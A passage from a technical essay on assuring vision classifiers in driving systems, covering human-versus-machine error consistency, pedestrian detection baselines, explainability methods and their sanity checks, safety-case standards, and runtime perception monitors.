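The measure treats all wrong answers alike. If the driver takes a distant pedestrian for a cyclist and the classifier takes her for a lamp post, they count as agreeing. Xu and colleagues therefore also measure how often two observers who are both wrong give the same label. With low-contrast images, they found that people and models could agree fairly well about which images were hard and still give different wrong answers.

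A difference in accuracy also limits how high κ can be. Suppose people are right 90% of the time, a classifier is right 99% of the time, and the classifier is never wrong on an image that people get right. Its κ is still only 0.17, and the κ of a perfect classifier would be 0.

### From 2020 to the models of 2026

Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 image classifiers with people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. One test used 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these pictures, error consistency averaged 0.33 between pairs of people but was only 0.07 between ResNet-50 and people. It was 0.08 for AlexNet, a network from 2012, so eight years of rising accuracy had not made classifiers' mistakes more like people's on this test.

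The networks' mistakes resembled one another much more closely than they resembled people's. ResNet-50 and a network modelled on the primate brain had an error consistency of 0.71. Geirhos and colleagues found high agreement even between networks of quite different design, which makes it harder for a developer to catch one network's errors with another.

These early figures were less precise than they looked. Klein and colleagues recalculated the results of a larger follow-up with 52 models by repeatedly resampling the data. People were still clearly more consistent with each other than with the models, but models ranked next to each other had overlapping uncertainty ranges. In a simulation with 400 images, the uncertainty range for a single comparison was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images per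 observer, hard enough that accuracy is around 75% and no higher than 90%.

A classifier that errs once in 1,000 ordinary street images would make too few mistakes to compare with people's. The developer therefore has to use difficult images, and the result may not hold for easy ones, where a strange failure would be most alarming. Xu and colleagues found that even the ranking of models by how closely their mistakes match people's changes with difficulty. Convolutional networks (the older design, which includes ResNet-50) erred more like people than vision transformers did under mild distortion, but less like people under severe distortion. Models trained on images together with text were the most consistently human-like, though none matched people nearly as closely as people matched each other.

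Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, found that simply blurring pictures before a model classifies them narrows the gap. For one large model trained on images and text, this raised consistency with people from 0.28 to 0.37, compared with 0.43 between people. Their explanation is that the eye and the early stages of the visual system also lose fine detail when a picture appears only briefly. But the model became more like people partly by becoming less accurate, with its accuracy falling from 78% to 72%, exactly the human figure on those images.

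Some of that trade-off follows from how consistency is calculated. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible consistency with the people in this dataset is 0.67, for a model with only 67% accuracy. As a model's accuracy approaches 100%, its consistency must approach zero.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), the most recent large comparison, tested 45 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, on black silhouettes of objects such as cars, bicycles and dogs. It compared their answers with existing public data from ten people. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those were also as consistent with people as people were with each other (0.49). Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent of the four. The median consistency of the other 30 was 78% of the human figure.

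A machine can now be more accurate than people and still make mistakes on much the same images. But the test had only 80 silhouettes, far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, and scores for pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. Athreya and Malladi describe the leading models as on a par with people, not better, which seems right. They also found that a model could resemble people on one task and not on another, so a result for silhouettes may not hold for cyclists in the rain.

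Other tests still find large differences. In *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine local cues into a whole, three vision-language models recognised between 18% and 30% of 60 items, while two people who answered the same questions averaged 67%. On one of the benchmark's 12 task types, however, the best model scored 88%, above the human average of 71%. Two people are too few to establish a human baseline, but the overall gap is large enough that it is unlikely to be only noise.

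### Training on human judgements of similarity

Blurring changes which images a model gets wrong, while another approach changes which things it treats as alike. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) started with people's judgments about which of three pictures was the odd one out. They adjusted a large vision model until its answers resembled people's, used it to generate a much larger set of artificial answers, and trained other models on those.

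Before this training, one model placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because their textures, colours or backgrounds were similar. Afterwards it placed them near other animals. On questions that compared broadly different things, the models' rate of agreement with the majority human answer rose from between 36% and 57% to between 66% and 69%. The models also became less certain on the questions that took people longer to answer.

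In this case, the models became more human-like without losing accuracy. When they had to learn a category from a single example, 32 of 40 results improved. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them.

The two results are compatible because Wolff's blurred model came to fail on the images that people fail on, while the models that Muttenthaler and colleagues trained learned to group things more as people do. A driving classifier with only the second property could recognise cyclists whom people miss in the dark and, when it does make a mistake, confuse a cyclist with a pedestrian rather than with a signpost. Muttenthaler and colleagues did not test this on street scenes.

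### Are detectors better than people at finding pedestrians?

Comparing detectors with people requires a human score on the same images. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (Zhang, Benenson and colleagues, 2016) provides one for Caltech-USA, a set of video filmed from a car driving around Los Angeles. Experts marked each pedestrian in the test frames by drawing a line from the top of the head to the point between the feet, and software turned the line into a box. They saw the frames in random order, without the neighbouring frames, because most detectors at the time also worked on single images. Two annotators marked the same subset, about a tenth of the frames, and their results differed by one box.

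When the detectors were set to find about 95% of the pedestrians, the best one made ten times as many errors as the human experts. One leading detector often reported tree leaves, traffic lights and other upright objects as people. It also missed many small or partly hidden pedestrians. The small figures were hard to detect because they had too few pixels, not because of blur or poor contrast.

The human lead disappeared when Zhang and colleagues required a very close overlap with the reference boxes, because of errors in the reference labels. The original annotators had labelled only some frames, and software had filled in the rest by moving each box in a straight line. People bob up and down as they walk, so many boxes were slightly off, and the experts scored lower for putting theirs in the right place.

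*Multispectral Pedestrian Detection via Simultaneous Detection and Segmentation* (2018) repeated the exercise with pairs of colour and thermal images. Annotators had to check both images because some pedestrians were visible in only one. At a rate of about one false alarm in 50 images, the best detectors missed eight times as many pedestrians as the annotators. The paper attributes the annotators' advantage to prior knowledge, such as how to tell a statue from a person.

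It is unclear whether current detectors have passed either baseline. They have improved, but newer papers tend to report scores on other datasets, without a human score for comparison. *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020) still judged results for heavily hidden pedestrians on the Caltech images far from satisfactory. *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling for Low-Light Camera-Based VRU Detection* (2026) cites an average miss rate of 38.9% as the state of the art on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd scenes. People might also miss many of the half-hidden figures in a crowd, so without a human score nobody can tell how much of the 38.9% is due to flaws in the detector.

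Passing these baselines would not show that a detector sees as well as a driver, because the annotators did not have to watch the road and had no moving picture to help them. *DriveStreamBench* (2026) comes closer to driving. Its 24 participants, all with at least five years' experience, watched short clips from a front camera and could press a key once per clip to give an alert. But they sat at a flat screen with no sound, no side vision and no car to control, and the paper warns against using their scores to estimate real driving performance.

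### The argument from strange error

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* that even if detectors pass and miss fewer pedestrians than people do, this would not settle how far to rely on them. They write mainly about medicine, and imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a program that is right in 990. When the two disagree about a patient, the program seems the obvious one to believe.

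Their reply uses a thought experiment by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger is nearly always right about whether a picture shows a cube, but he occasionally calls a cube a hippopotamus. Most of us would wonder whether Roger knows what a cube is, however good his average. We can usually judge people by counting their errors because we make similar mistakes ourselves and know roughly what they look like. We lack this background knowledge about a machine, so we need to know what kinds of mistakes it makes as well as how many.

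The term "strange error" refers to a classifier's mistake that results from a change in the input that people would not notice or would think irrelevant, and that people who knew the right answer would find radically wrong. An attacker can provoke such errors, but they also occur with ordinary photographs.

The first property makes strange errors hard to guard against. If a detector fails in fog, the developer can test it in fog and make the car slow down, but a failure caused by a pattern that no person would notice gives the developer no such condition to test. The second property also matters for driving. A driving system may have only eight categories, which limits how radically it can mislabel an object, but it can still make about as radical an error as possible by answering "nothing there" when a pedestrian is in plain view.

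On most philosophical accounts, people are to blame for a harm only if they knew it was likely, or would have known if they had taken proper care. Nobody can foresee what a particular strange error will be, so Rathkopf and Heinrichs conclude that engineers are not culpable for it in the usual way, and that victims need compensation that does not depend on finding someone to blame. They still hold companies responsible for careless testing and for ignoring the fact that strange errors happen.

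This argument is persuasive about single errors but less so about patterns of errors. The developers of a detector that misses people in reflective clothing could not have predicted which road worker it would miss, but they could have tested it on road workers.

An obvious way to limit strange errors is to ban any model whose answers can be further from the truth than an agreed distance. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt this idea for two reasons. Testing cannot prove that a model will never exceed the limit, and the rule could force people to replace an accurate model that occasionally makes strange errors with a less accurate one whose errors are more familiar.

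Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, try to correct such errors instead. Their software uses a classifier's scores to estimate whether its answer is wrong in a "non-human" way, and if so switches to the best answer in the opposite group. On images of skin lesions, this reduced confusions between benign and malignant by 34%. But Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that people make some of these errors too, so their method really targets harmful errors rather than strange ones. A person could also make the potentially fatal mistake of overlooking a man in dark clothes at night, while a stranger error, such as labelling a parked van as a shed, may do no harm. The method also needs an answer to correct, so it could not restore a pedestrian the detector never reported.

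It can be hard to say which errors are strange. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) gives the example of a Gemini model that described a lamp as a second gun. A frightened witness might make the same mistake, even though it sounds absurd.

### The argument for different mistakes

The opposing view is that people are a poor model to copy, because they miss pedestrians at night, in glare and when they are tired. Lidar works in the dark and radar works in fog. In the 2018 study, the colour and thermal images each showed people who were not visible in the other. A system that failed wherever human eyes fail would lose the benefit of these sensors.

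Different mistakes are also useful when one observer can cover for another, so human-like error is a defect in driver assistance. In the first example, the driver and the classifier each missed ten out of 100 images. If the classifier is an emergency braking system and the images stand for 100 pedestrians, the pedestrians in danger are those whom both miss. There is one such person if the errors are unrelated, three if the error consistency is 0.22, and ten if consistency is perfect.

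*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found that when a vision-language model misses an object or reports one that isn't there, it tends to repeat the error when asked again. Having the model review its own draft brought no net gain in one of the two tests. A second model was better at detecting the first one's errors because it shared only some of them.

The case for classifiers that make humanlike mistakes is stronger for driverless cars, which have no driver to cover for them. People outside the car adjust to the mistakes they expect from drivers. A pedestrian in dark clothes on an unlit road knows to be careful, but one on a crossing at noon assumes that the car has detected her. Missing the second pedestrian is more dangerous because she will not be ready to jump out of the way.

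That is a reason to avoid errors where people would succeed, and no reason at all to fail where people fail. Error consistency mixes the two. Suppose people miss 50 of 1,000 pedestrians in a test, and a developer has to choose between two detectors:

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses pedestrians whom people see | 20 | 20 |
| Misses pedestrians whom people also miss | 30 | 0 |
| Total missed | 50 | 20 |
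| Error consistency with people | 0.58 | −0.03 |

B is the better detector because it does as well as A on the pedestrians people see and also finds all 50 that people miss. But A's errors resemble people's far more closely, so a developer who used error consistency as a target would choose A.

### What to put in a safety case

To satisfy people who worry about strange errors, a safety case would have to describe the classifier's errors and report how often it fails on things people find easy, in addition to listing error rates. It would also have to state that some failures will be of kinds nobody has thought of, and describe what limits the damage when they occur, such as a second sensor or a lower speed.

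The opposing view is that a safety case should compare the number and severity of the machine's errors with a human benchmark, and give the machine full credit for detecting what people cannot. On this view, error consistency is still useful for comparing the system's own sensors, where a developer wants it to be low.

Both sides could use the first row of the table. To fill it in, a developer needs several people to look for pedestrians in the test images under realistic time limits. To fill in the second row, the developer also needs a way to identify pedestrians whom those people missed. Labels based on the camera image alone would leave out these pedestrians, so B's extra detections would be counted as false alarms. Thermal cameras may help, and *Stereo LWIR-RGB Automatic Labeling* uses them to label pedestrians and cyclists in low-light images.

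None of the main standards appears to call for comparing a classifier's mistakes with people's. The false negative and false positive rates in UL 4600 count errors whether or not a person would have made them. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to identify the inputs on which a system fails. Developers could sort those failures by how easy people find the inputs, but the requirement does not include this step. The closest match is in ISO/IEC TR 5469, which is only guidance. It includes a question about whether results stay stable across inputs that people would group together, which is in effect a test for the first property of strange error. The question does not cover how wrong the answer is when the result changes.

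## Evidence about why a classifier decides as it does

A classifier can also give the right answer for a reason no person would accept. Suppose nearly every pedestrian in a collection of street photographs is on a zebra crossing. A classifier can then score well by detecting the stripes, but miss a pedestrian who steps out between two parked cars. Testing it on photographs from the same collection would not reveal the problem.

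Some safety engineers want evidence about why a classifier decides as it does, as well as its error rate. According to *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024), ISO 21448 recommends analysing the interpretability of learned software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data, not artefacts. Developers can make this analysis one of their pass/fail criteria. Delseny and colleagues list explainability among the seven main challenges of certifying machine learning.

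### The horse classifier and the source tag

In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did very well on the test images for categories such as car, train and horse. For some horse pictures, one classifier, a neural network, relied on the horse and its rider. The other, an older design called a Fisher vector classifier, relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a previously unnoticed line of text naming their source.

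When Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the text out of horse photographs, the older model's horse score fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. Pasting the text onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older model's classification from "car" to "horse".

Researchers call this the Clever Hans effect. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was responding to his questioners' faces, and he could not answer when he couldn't see one. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives another example, a model that recognised wolves by the snow behind them.

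Newer models have the same weakness. *UNBOX* (2026) describes vision transformers that predict a space bar in any typing scene, even when the key is not visible, and *SpurLens* (2025) found that models combining images and text are still highly susceptible to such cues. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) includes a test with artificial images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Most standard methods for making a classifier ignore the setting failed almost completely on this test.

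A classifier can sometimes use the setting appropriately. Drivers also expect pedestrians near crossings, which helps them recognise a blurred figure there. The classifier goes wrong when it relies on the setting instead of the object, and so reports a pedestrian on an empty crossing or misses one on a motorway. Somebody has to decide how much use of context is acceptable, because the methods below cannot determine this.

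### How the main methods work

A heat map colours each part of an image by how much it contributed to the answer. The simplest kind calculates a gradient for each pixel, which measures how much the score for "pedestrian" would change if that pixel changed slightly. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method that instead divides the score *f*(*x*) among the pixels, so that the shares *R* add up to the whole:

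Σ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

The map shows which part of the image the network relied on, but not which features of that part. Fresz and colleagues note that a highlighted area could mean that the network used an object's shape or only its texture.

Feature-attribution scores do the same for named quantities. The most popular method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. Suppose a classifier's pedestrian score is 0.1 for an empty street, 0.6 with a human figure, 0.3 with a zebra crossing and 0.9 with both. Adding the figure raises the score by 0.5 on an empty street and by 0.6 if the crossing is already there, so the figure's share is the average, 0.55. The crossing's share, calculated the same way, is 0.25. The two shares add up to the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9, and SHAP would rank the figure above the crossing.

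A counterfactual example is a changed input for which the classifier gives a different answer. If removing the stripes from an image changes the answer from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian", the stripes affected the decision. The result is easy to understand, but it covers only one change to one image.

A method called TCAV tests for a human concept, such as stripes, inside the network. A developer collects pictures of the concept along with random pictures, and software finds the direction in the network's internal activity that best separates the two sets. The software then counts how often a small step towards "stripes" would raise the pedestrian score. TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of.

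Causal models aim to show what would happen if somebody intervened. A structural causal model is a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, with an equation for each effect. Suppose a detector misses more pedestrians when the car's headlights are on. The headlights are not to blame, because darkness leads both to the lights being on and to the misses, and switching them off would make things worse. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the difference as

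E[misses | headlights on] ≠ E[misses | do(headlights on)]

The left side is the average number of misses in recordings where the lights happened to be on, whereas the right side is the average if somebody switched them on regardless of the conditions. Pearl argues that calculating the right side from recordings requires assumptions about what causes what.

### Testing whether heat maps depend on the network

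A heat map that highlights a pedestrian's outline looks convincing, but it may not depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions should change a great deal.

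Plain gradients passed, and so did Grad-CAM, a common method that produces a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative influences as it works back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. The maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. A developer could see a crisp outline of a pedestrian and conclude that the network had recognised the pedestrian's shape, even though an untrained network would have produced the same map.

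Other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the image fades in from a blank one, the map still showed a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But it almost immediately stopped distinguishing pixels that counted for the answer from pixels that counted against it. A reviewer who judged the maps by eye could easily have missed this change.

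In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so the network could only memorise them. The network reached over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the images.

These experiments used classifiers, but Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, repeated the random-weights test with three detectors and four kinds of heat map, and scored how strongly the maps responded. The choice of detector affected the scores more than the choice of method. All four methods, including guided backpropagation, got the top score of 7 with EfficientDet-D0, but guided backpropagation scored 1 with the older Faster R-CNN. Padmanabhan and colleagues explain that EfficientDet-D0 lacks the component at which guided backpropagation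 discards some gradients, so the method reduces to plain gradients.

The scores are rough because they come from only 15 images judged by eye. But a developer clearly cannot cite a test on somebody else's network as proof that a heat-map method works. Results also varied between object classes, so a method that works for cars may need a separate check for pedestrians. The test is open to dispute, since guided backpropagation passed a later version that combined several objects in one image.

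### Finding a cue nobody suspected

A heat map can depend on the network and still be little help in finding a cue that the network wrongly relies on. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to rely on a cue planted in the images: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as defective if adding the cue switched its answer to the class paired with that cue more than 85% of the time.

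When people knew which cue to look for and had images that contained it, they could use heat maps and concept tests to find the tag and the stripes, but the blur was much harder to find. When the images did not contain the cue, neither method reliably distinguished a defective network from a sound one. The heat maps also highlighted the tag even in networks that did not rely on it.

Two hundred people then said whether they would recommend a model that recognises dog breeds, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median answers for defective models.

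| Explanation shown | Not told about possible cues | Told about possible cues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who knew about the cues and saw the concept test rejected the model. This is discouraging for a safety case, because a reviewer most needs help with the cues that nobody has listed. However, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations from sound and defective models in a different way and argues that some methods may be able to reveal unknown cues.

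A heat map can only highlight something in the image, so it cannot show that a missing feature caused an error. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network had learned to rely on a patch planted in its training images, and it often labelled sheep without the patch as cows. Grad-CAM, a heat-map method, highlighted the sheep, although the error came from the missing patch. That cause became visible only when the researchers traced the answer back to regions of the training images.

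Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote software that groups heat maps with similar patterns, so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. For horses, it found four groups: a horse with its rider, the source tag in upright pictures, the source tag in wide ones, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also exposed a flaw in the neural network that had passed the horse test. The network partly recognised aeroplanes by the strips of plain blue sky that software adds to the edges of a photograph to make it square. People had already looked through heat maps for all 20 categories without noticing this.

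Even then, a person has to recognise the cue as wrong. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) discusses networks that detected a viral infection in chest X-rays partly by relying on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. The heat maps correctly showed this reliance, but they highlighted the markers in the same way as cloudy patches in the lung. A radiologist knows that a marker is not a symptom. It is less obvious to a reviewer whether a pedestrian detector that relies on the pavement under people's feet is using a shortcut or a sensible way to judge where they are standing.

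### Nineteen criteria from four safety documents

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), all of the chipmaker NVIDIA, argue in *Output Type Before Quality* that even a trustworthy explanation may be the wrong kind of evidence for a safety case. They derived 19 criteria from AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262, and assigned them to seven stages in the life of a driving system, from identifying hazards to investigating incidents.

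Priyadershi and colleagues' main example is a clause of ISO/PAS 8800. As they quote it, the clause describes how a triggering condition activates a weakness and causes an error that can spread through the system. With a backlit pedestrian, for example, the low sun would cause the classifier to miss the pedestrian, and the car would keep going. They conclude that an explanation must contain a directed path from the input condition to the hazardous behaviour. SHAP might rank sun angle first, contrast second and distance third, but this ranking does not show whether the sun lowered the contrast or how either led to the miss. Better software would make the ranking more accurate without adding this information.

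They scored six classes of method: SHAP, Grad-CAM, counterfactual examples, structural causal models, causal tracing, and the written reasons that some driving models produce along with their decisions. A method gets 2 points if its type of output satisfies a criterion, 1 if it does so partly and 0 if it cannot. A counterfactual example, for instance, gets 1 point for the directed path because it shows only one path at a time. The gap at each stage is

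gap = (best causal score − best other score) / (2 × number of criteria)

| Stage | Best causal method | Best other method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 62% |
| Data management | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| Incident investigation | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 50% |

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary wherever the gap is at least 30%, as it is at these three stages. At the other four stages, including verification and monitoring in use, other methods did as well or better. Structural causal models fully satisfied 16 of the 19 criteria and failed none, while Grad-CAM failed 14.

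The result depends heavily on how they interpret the standards. Where a clause requires causal evidence, they take this in Pearl's sense, to mean evidence about what an intervention would do. They acknowledge that this is their choice and that causal methods would have less of an advantage under other interpretations. For example, an engineer might think a clause on causes and effects requires only a well-reasoned account of how the failure happened. Some criteria are also less closely based on the text than others. The requirement to separate root causes from symptoms, for instance, formalises something they consider implied.

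On their reading, the scores for the directed path are almost automatic, since a causal model consists of arrows and a ranking has none. The warning is still useful to a developer who was about to list a SHAP ranking under "causes". But the rubric does not score another option, which is for engineers to draw the arrows by hand, as they have long done to trace faults to accidents. They could draw such a chain for the backlit pedestrian and support each link with heat maps, test results and dataset counts.

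### The pilot on 1,996 driving clips

A causal model with misplaced or missing arrows could still get full marks on the rubric. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore tried three of the six methods on a driving model that plans a path from camera images and outputs its reasoning in words. They added seven kinds of disturbance (brightness, darkness, noise, fog, motion blur, rain and a blocked sensor) at several strengths to 1,996 real driving clips and measured how far each one moved the planned path.

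They used software to learn a causal model from the results, and repeated this with ten different divisions of the data. The model linked brightness, darkness and noise to the change in path every time, but never linked fog, motion blur, rain or the blocked sensor to it. With a looser statistical threshold, the model also linked fog, but it didn't link the other three at any threshold they tried. A simple comparison of each disturbance with the clean clips showed an effect for all seven.

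Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the missing arrows to their statistical test, which worked poorly because these disturbances had smaller effects and appeared in few rows of the data. When they tried to identify the active disturbance from its later effects alone, they were right 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common one.

SHAP gave somewhat better clues. In failures where the written reasons had not changed, it placed the active disturbance among its top five features 52.9% of the time. In one clip, however, extra brightness moved the planned path by 32 metres as the car slowly approached a stop signal, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth and the causal model identified a downstream symptom.

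The best causal evidence in this pilot came from an ordinary controlled test that compared clean and foggy versions of the same clip. Priyadershi and colleagues added the fog themselves and changed nothing else, so the difference between the versions measures the effect of an intervention, which is what Pearl's notation represents. Cutting the source tag out of a horse photograph works in the same way. They describe the comparison as correlational evidence that can serve as a useful screen, which seems too modest. The comparison does not show the steps between the fog and the bad path, and nobody can rerun a real crash in better weather, so causal models may still have a place in investigations.

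The pilot covers one driving model and one dataset and measures planned paths instead of labels. Priyadershi and colleagues also did the rubric scoring themselves. They propose having outside raters repeat it and say they will downgrade any verdict those raters contest.

### The York argument for interpretability

A safety case that includes explanations has to argue that they are good enough. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer a template for this, developed at the University of York. Its main claim is that the model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context", and three supporting claims follow:

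- The method is right: it explains the correct thing and is faithful to how the model works.
- The context is right: the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and in the right setting.
- The format is right: those people can understand it.

The template requires the developer to name an audience and a purpose. An engineer looking for gaps in the data needs to understand the whole model, while an accident investigator needs to understand one decision. Ward and Habli suggest that a car's decisions may need explaining only after an incident, whereas a diagnostic tool's may need explaining for every patient. Ward adds in a web guide, *Interpretability requirements*, that if a project's developers cannot tolerate any accident, predicting the model's behaviour may matter more to them than explaining it afterwards.

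Faithfulness is the hardest claim to support. Ward and Habli warn that even explanations that closely match a model's outputs can mislead people. Such explanations may not capture causes, several quite different ones can fit equally well, and a tiny change to the input can produce an entirely different one. The random-weights test could provide evidence only by ruling out explanation methods that ignore the model.

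Ward and Habli's worked example avoids the problem. A system for diagnosing eye disease uses one network to turn a retinal scan into a map of the tissues and a second to turn the map into a diagnosis. Doctors work in much the same order, so they can check the map. Ward and Habli count this as faithful because the second network receives the map as its input, although nobody has explained either network.

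Many driving systems produce a similar intermediate output, the list of objects that goes to the planner. After the Tempe crash, investigators could use the recorded labels to trace how the software had reached its wrong predictions, but not why it had classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. An intermediate output makes the system easier to follow, but a safety case for the classifier still has to address the network that produces the list.

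The technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), published in September 2025, gives broader guidance that covers AI in general. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. As in the York template, an explanation can therefore make sense to engineers but not to a court. The specification helps organisations choose a method for each audience and stage and evaluate the explanations, and an annex covers concerns and limitations. Its methods include some that many engineers would call tests, such as error analysis and ablation (removing part of a system to see what changes).

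### Whether well-tested behaviour needs an explanation

Some experts think certifiers should rely on tests and leave explanations out. In early 2024, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in explainable AI and certification from German-speaking countries and found them divided. One group expected explanations to make little difference, because regulators can set performance thresholds and explanations of complex models are neither reliable nor complete. Almost all 15 doubted that anyone could truly measure explainability, which makes it hard to turn into a requirement.

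An interviewee with a background in neuroscience objected that people cannot meet this demand either. We often decide by intuition and justify the decision afterwards, and the justification may not match our actual motives. A driver who brakes for a child cannot explain how her visual system recognised the child, and driving examiners don't require her to. Another interviewee suggested that certification may have to become more utilitarian and accept AI if it is likely to reduce deaths and injuries on the road.

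Explanations also pose a practical problem as evidence. Two interviewees pointed out that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence fits the standard, but assume that the evidence itself is correct. An explanation can be wrong even if nobody intends to deceive, and different methods can give different explanations of the same decision, so a manufacturer could pick the most reassuring one.

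The other camp was mostly people who had used explanations to find errors during development. They wanted the safety case to include explanations as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for medicine, that such methods are valuable but not sufficient alone. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) include explanatory arguments among the types a safety case can use, but note that nobody can interpret the inner workings of large networks in causal terms.

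There is a strong case for relying on tests that separate the object from its usual surroundings. The horse classifier's tests did not, so its good score was misleading. A developer can fix such tests only after someone suspects that the classifier relies on the tag, and in that study the suspicion came from a heat map. Explanations therefore seem most useful for suggesting what to test. The safety case can then cite the test result, such as the miss rate for pedestrians on and off crossings, which does not depend on whether the heat map was faithful.

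Testing cannot show whether a classifier relies on an object or on a cue that accompanies it in all the available data. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* describes a hypothetical network that might be detecting either a disease or the posture of patients who have it. If the two always occur together, the test results are the same whichever one the network uses, and only a patient with the disease but a different posture would settle the question. Similarly, if every pedestrian in a carmaker's recordings is upright, the developer has to think of the case where someone has fallen over in the road, and then film it.

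## Keeping the evidence valid after release

No developer will think of every difficult case before release. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, ask whether any training set would have included a pedestrian thrown under a car's wheels, as in the Cruise crash. They add that difficult cases do not seem to become rarer as developers work through them, so cars will keep encountering new ones in service.

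Evidence can become invalid even for familiar objects, because a safety case describes one version of the software in one set of conditions. When a fleet moves into a second city, or from summer into winter, the mix of scenes changes. When the developer retrains the classifier, the error rates in the safety case are those of the old network. An update to the tracker or planner can change how much harm a misperception does. In the stopped-car example, the tracker dropped an object after nine misses in a row. If an update reduced this to five and changed nothing else, the limit on dangerous approaches for a detector that misses 10% of frames would rise from about one in 1,200 to one in 22.

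Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers collect field data and periodically re-evaluate their safety argument. That improves the next version, but a car already on the road has to determine within a fraction of a second whether to use its classifier's output.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is software that checks a perception component during use and signals when the car should not rely on its output. It has no reference labels to compare with that output while the car is driving, so it uses indirect signs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) describes several kinds of monitor. Some check whether the input differs from the training data, as an image full of smoke might. Others check whether the output is plausible, and could reject a detection of a pedestrian who appears to move 20 metres between two frames. Monitors can also look for unusual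 activity inside the network, but these may stop working properly when the developer retrains the network. A monitor can also predict errors from conditions such as the weather and the light.

A monitor can fail to flag an error or raise a false alarm, so Salvi and colleagues score it on three measures:

- Safety gain is the share of inputs on which the classifier is wrong and the monitor flags it.
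- Residual hazard is the share on which the classifier is wrong and the monitor does not flag it.
- Availability cost is the share on which the classifier is right but the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and the monitor flags 60 of those errors and 90 correct classifications. The monitor's safety gain is 0.06 (60 errors caught), its residual hazard is 0.04 (40 errors missed), and its availability cost is 0.09 (90 false alarms). Flagging every image would eliminate the residual hazard, but the car could not drive.

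### A monitor with readable rules

Salvi and colleagues wanted a monitor whose warnings people could understand. They ran YOLOv5x6, a publicly available detector, on street photographs from a driving dataset and recorded when it missed an object. Each photograph had labels for weather, type of scene and time of day, and they added measures of brightness, contrast, clearness and blur. Software then sorted 6,127 photographs into ten clusters of similar conditions and learned a rule for each cluster that predicts whether the detector will be reliable in such conditions.

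The rules are "fuzzy" because a photograph can belong to a cluster to a greater or lesser degree:

membership = 1 / (1 + *d*² / σ²)

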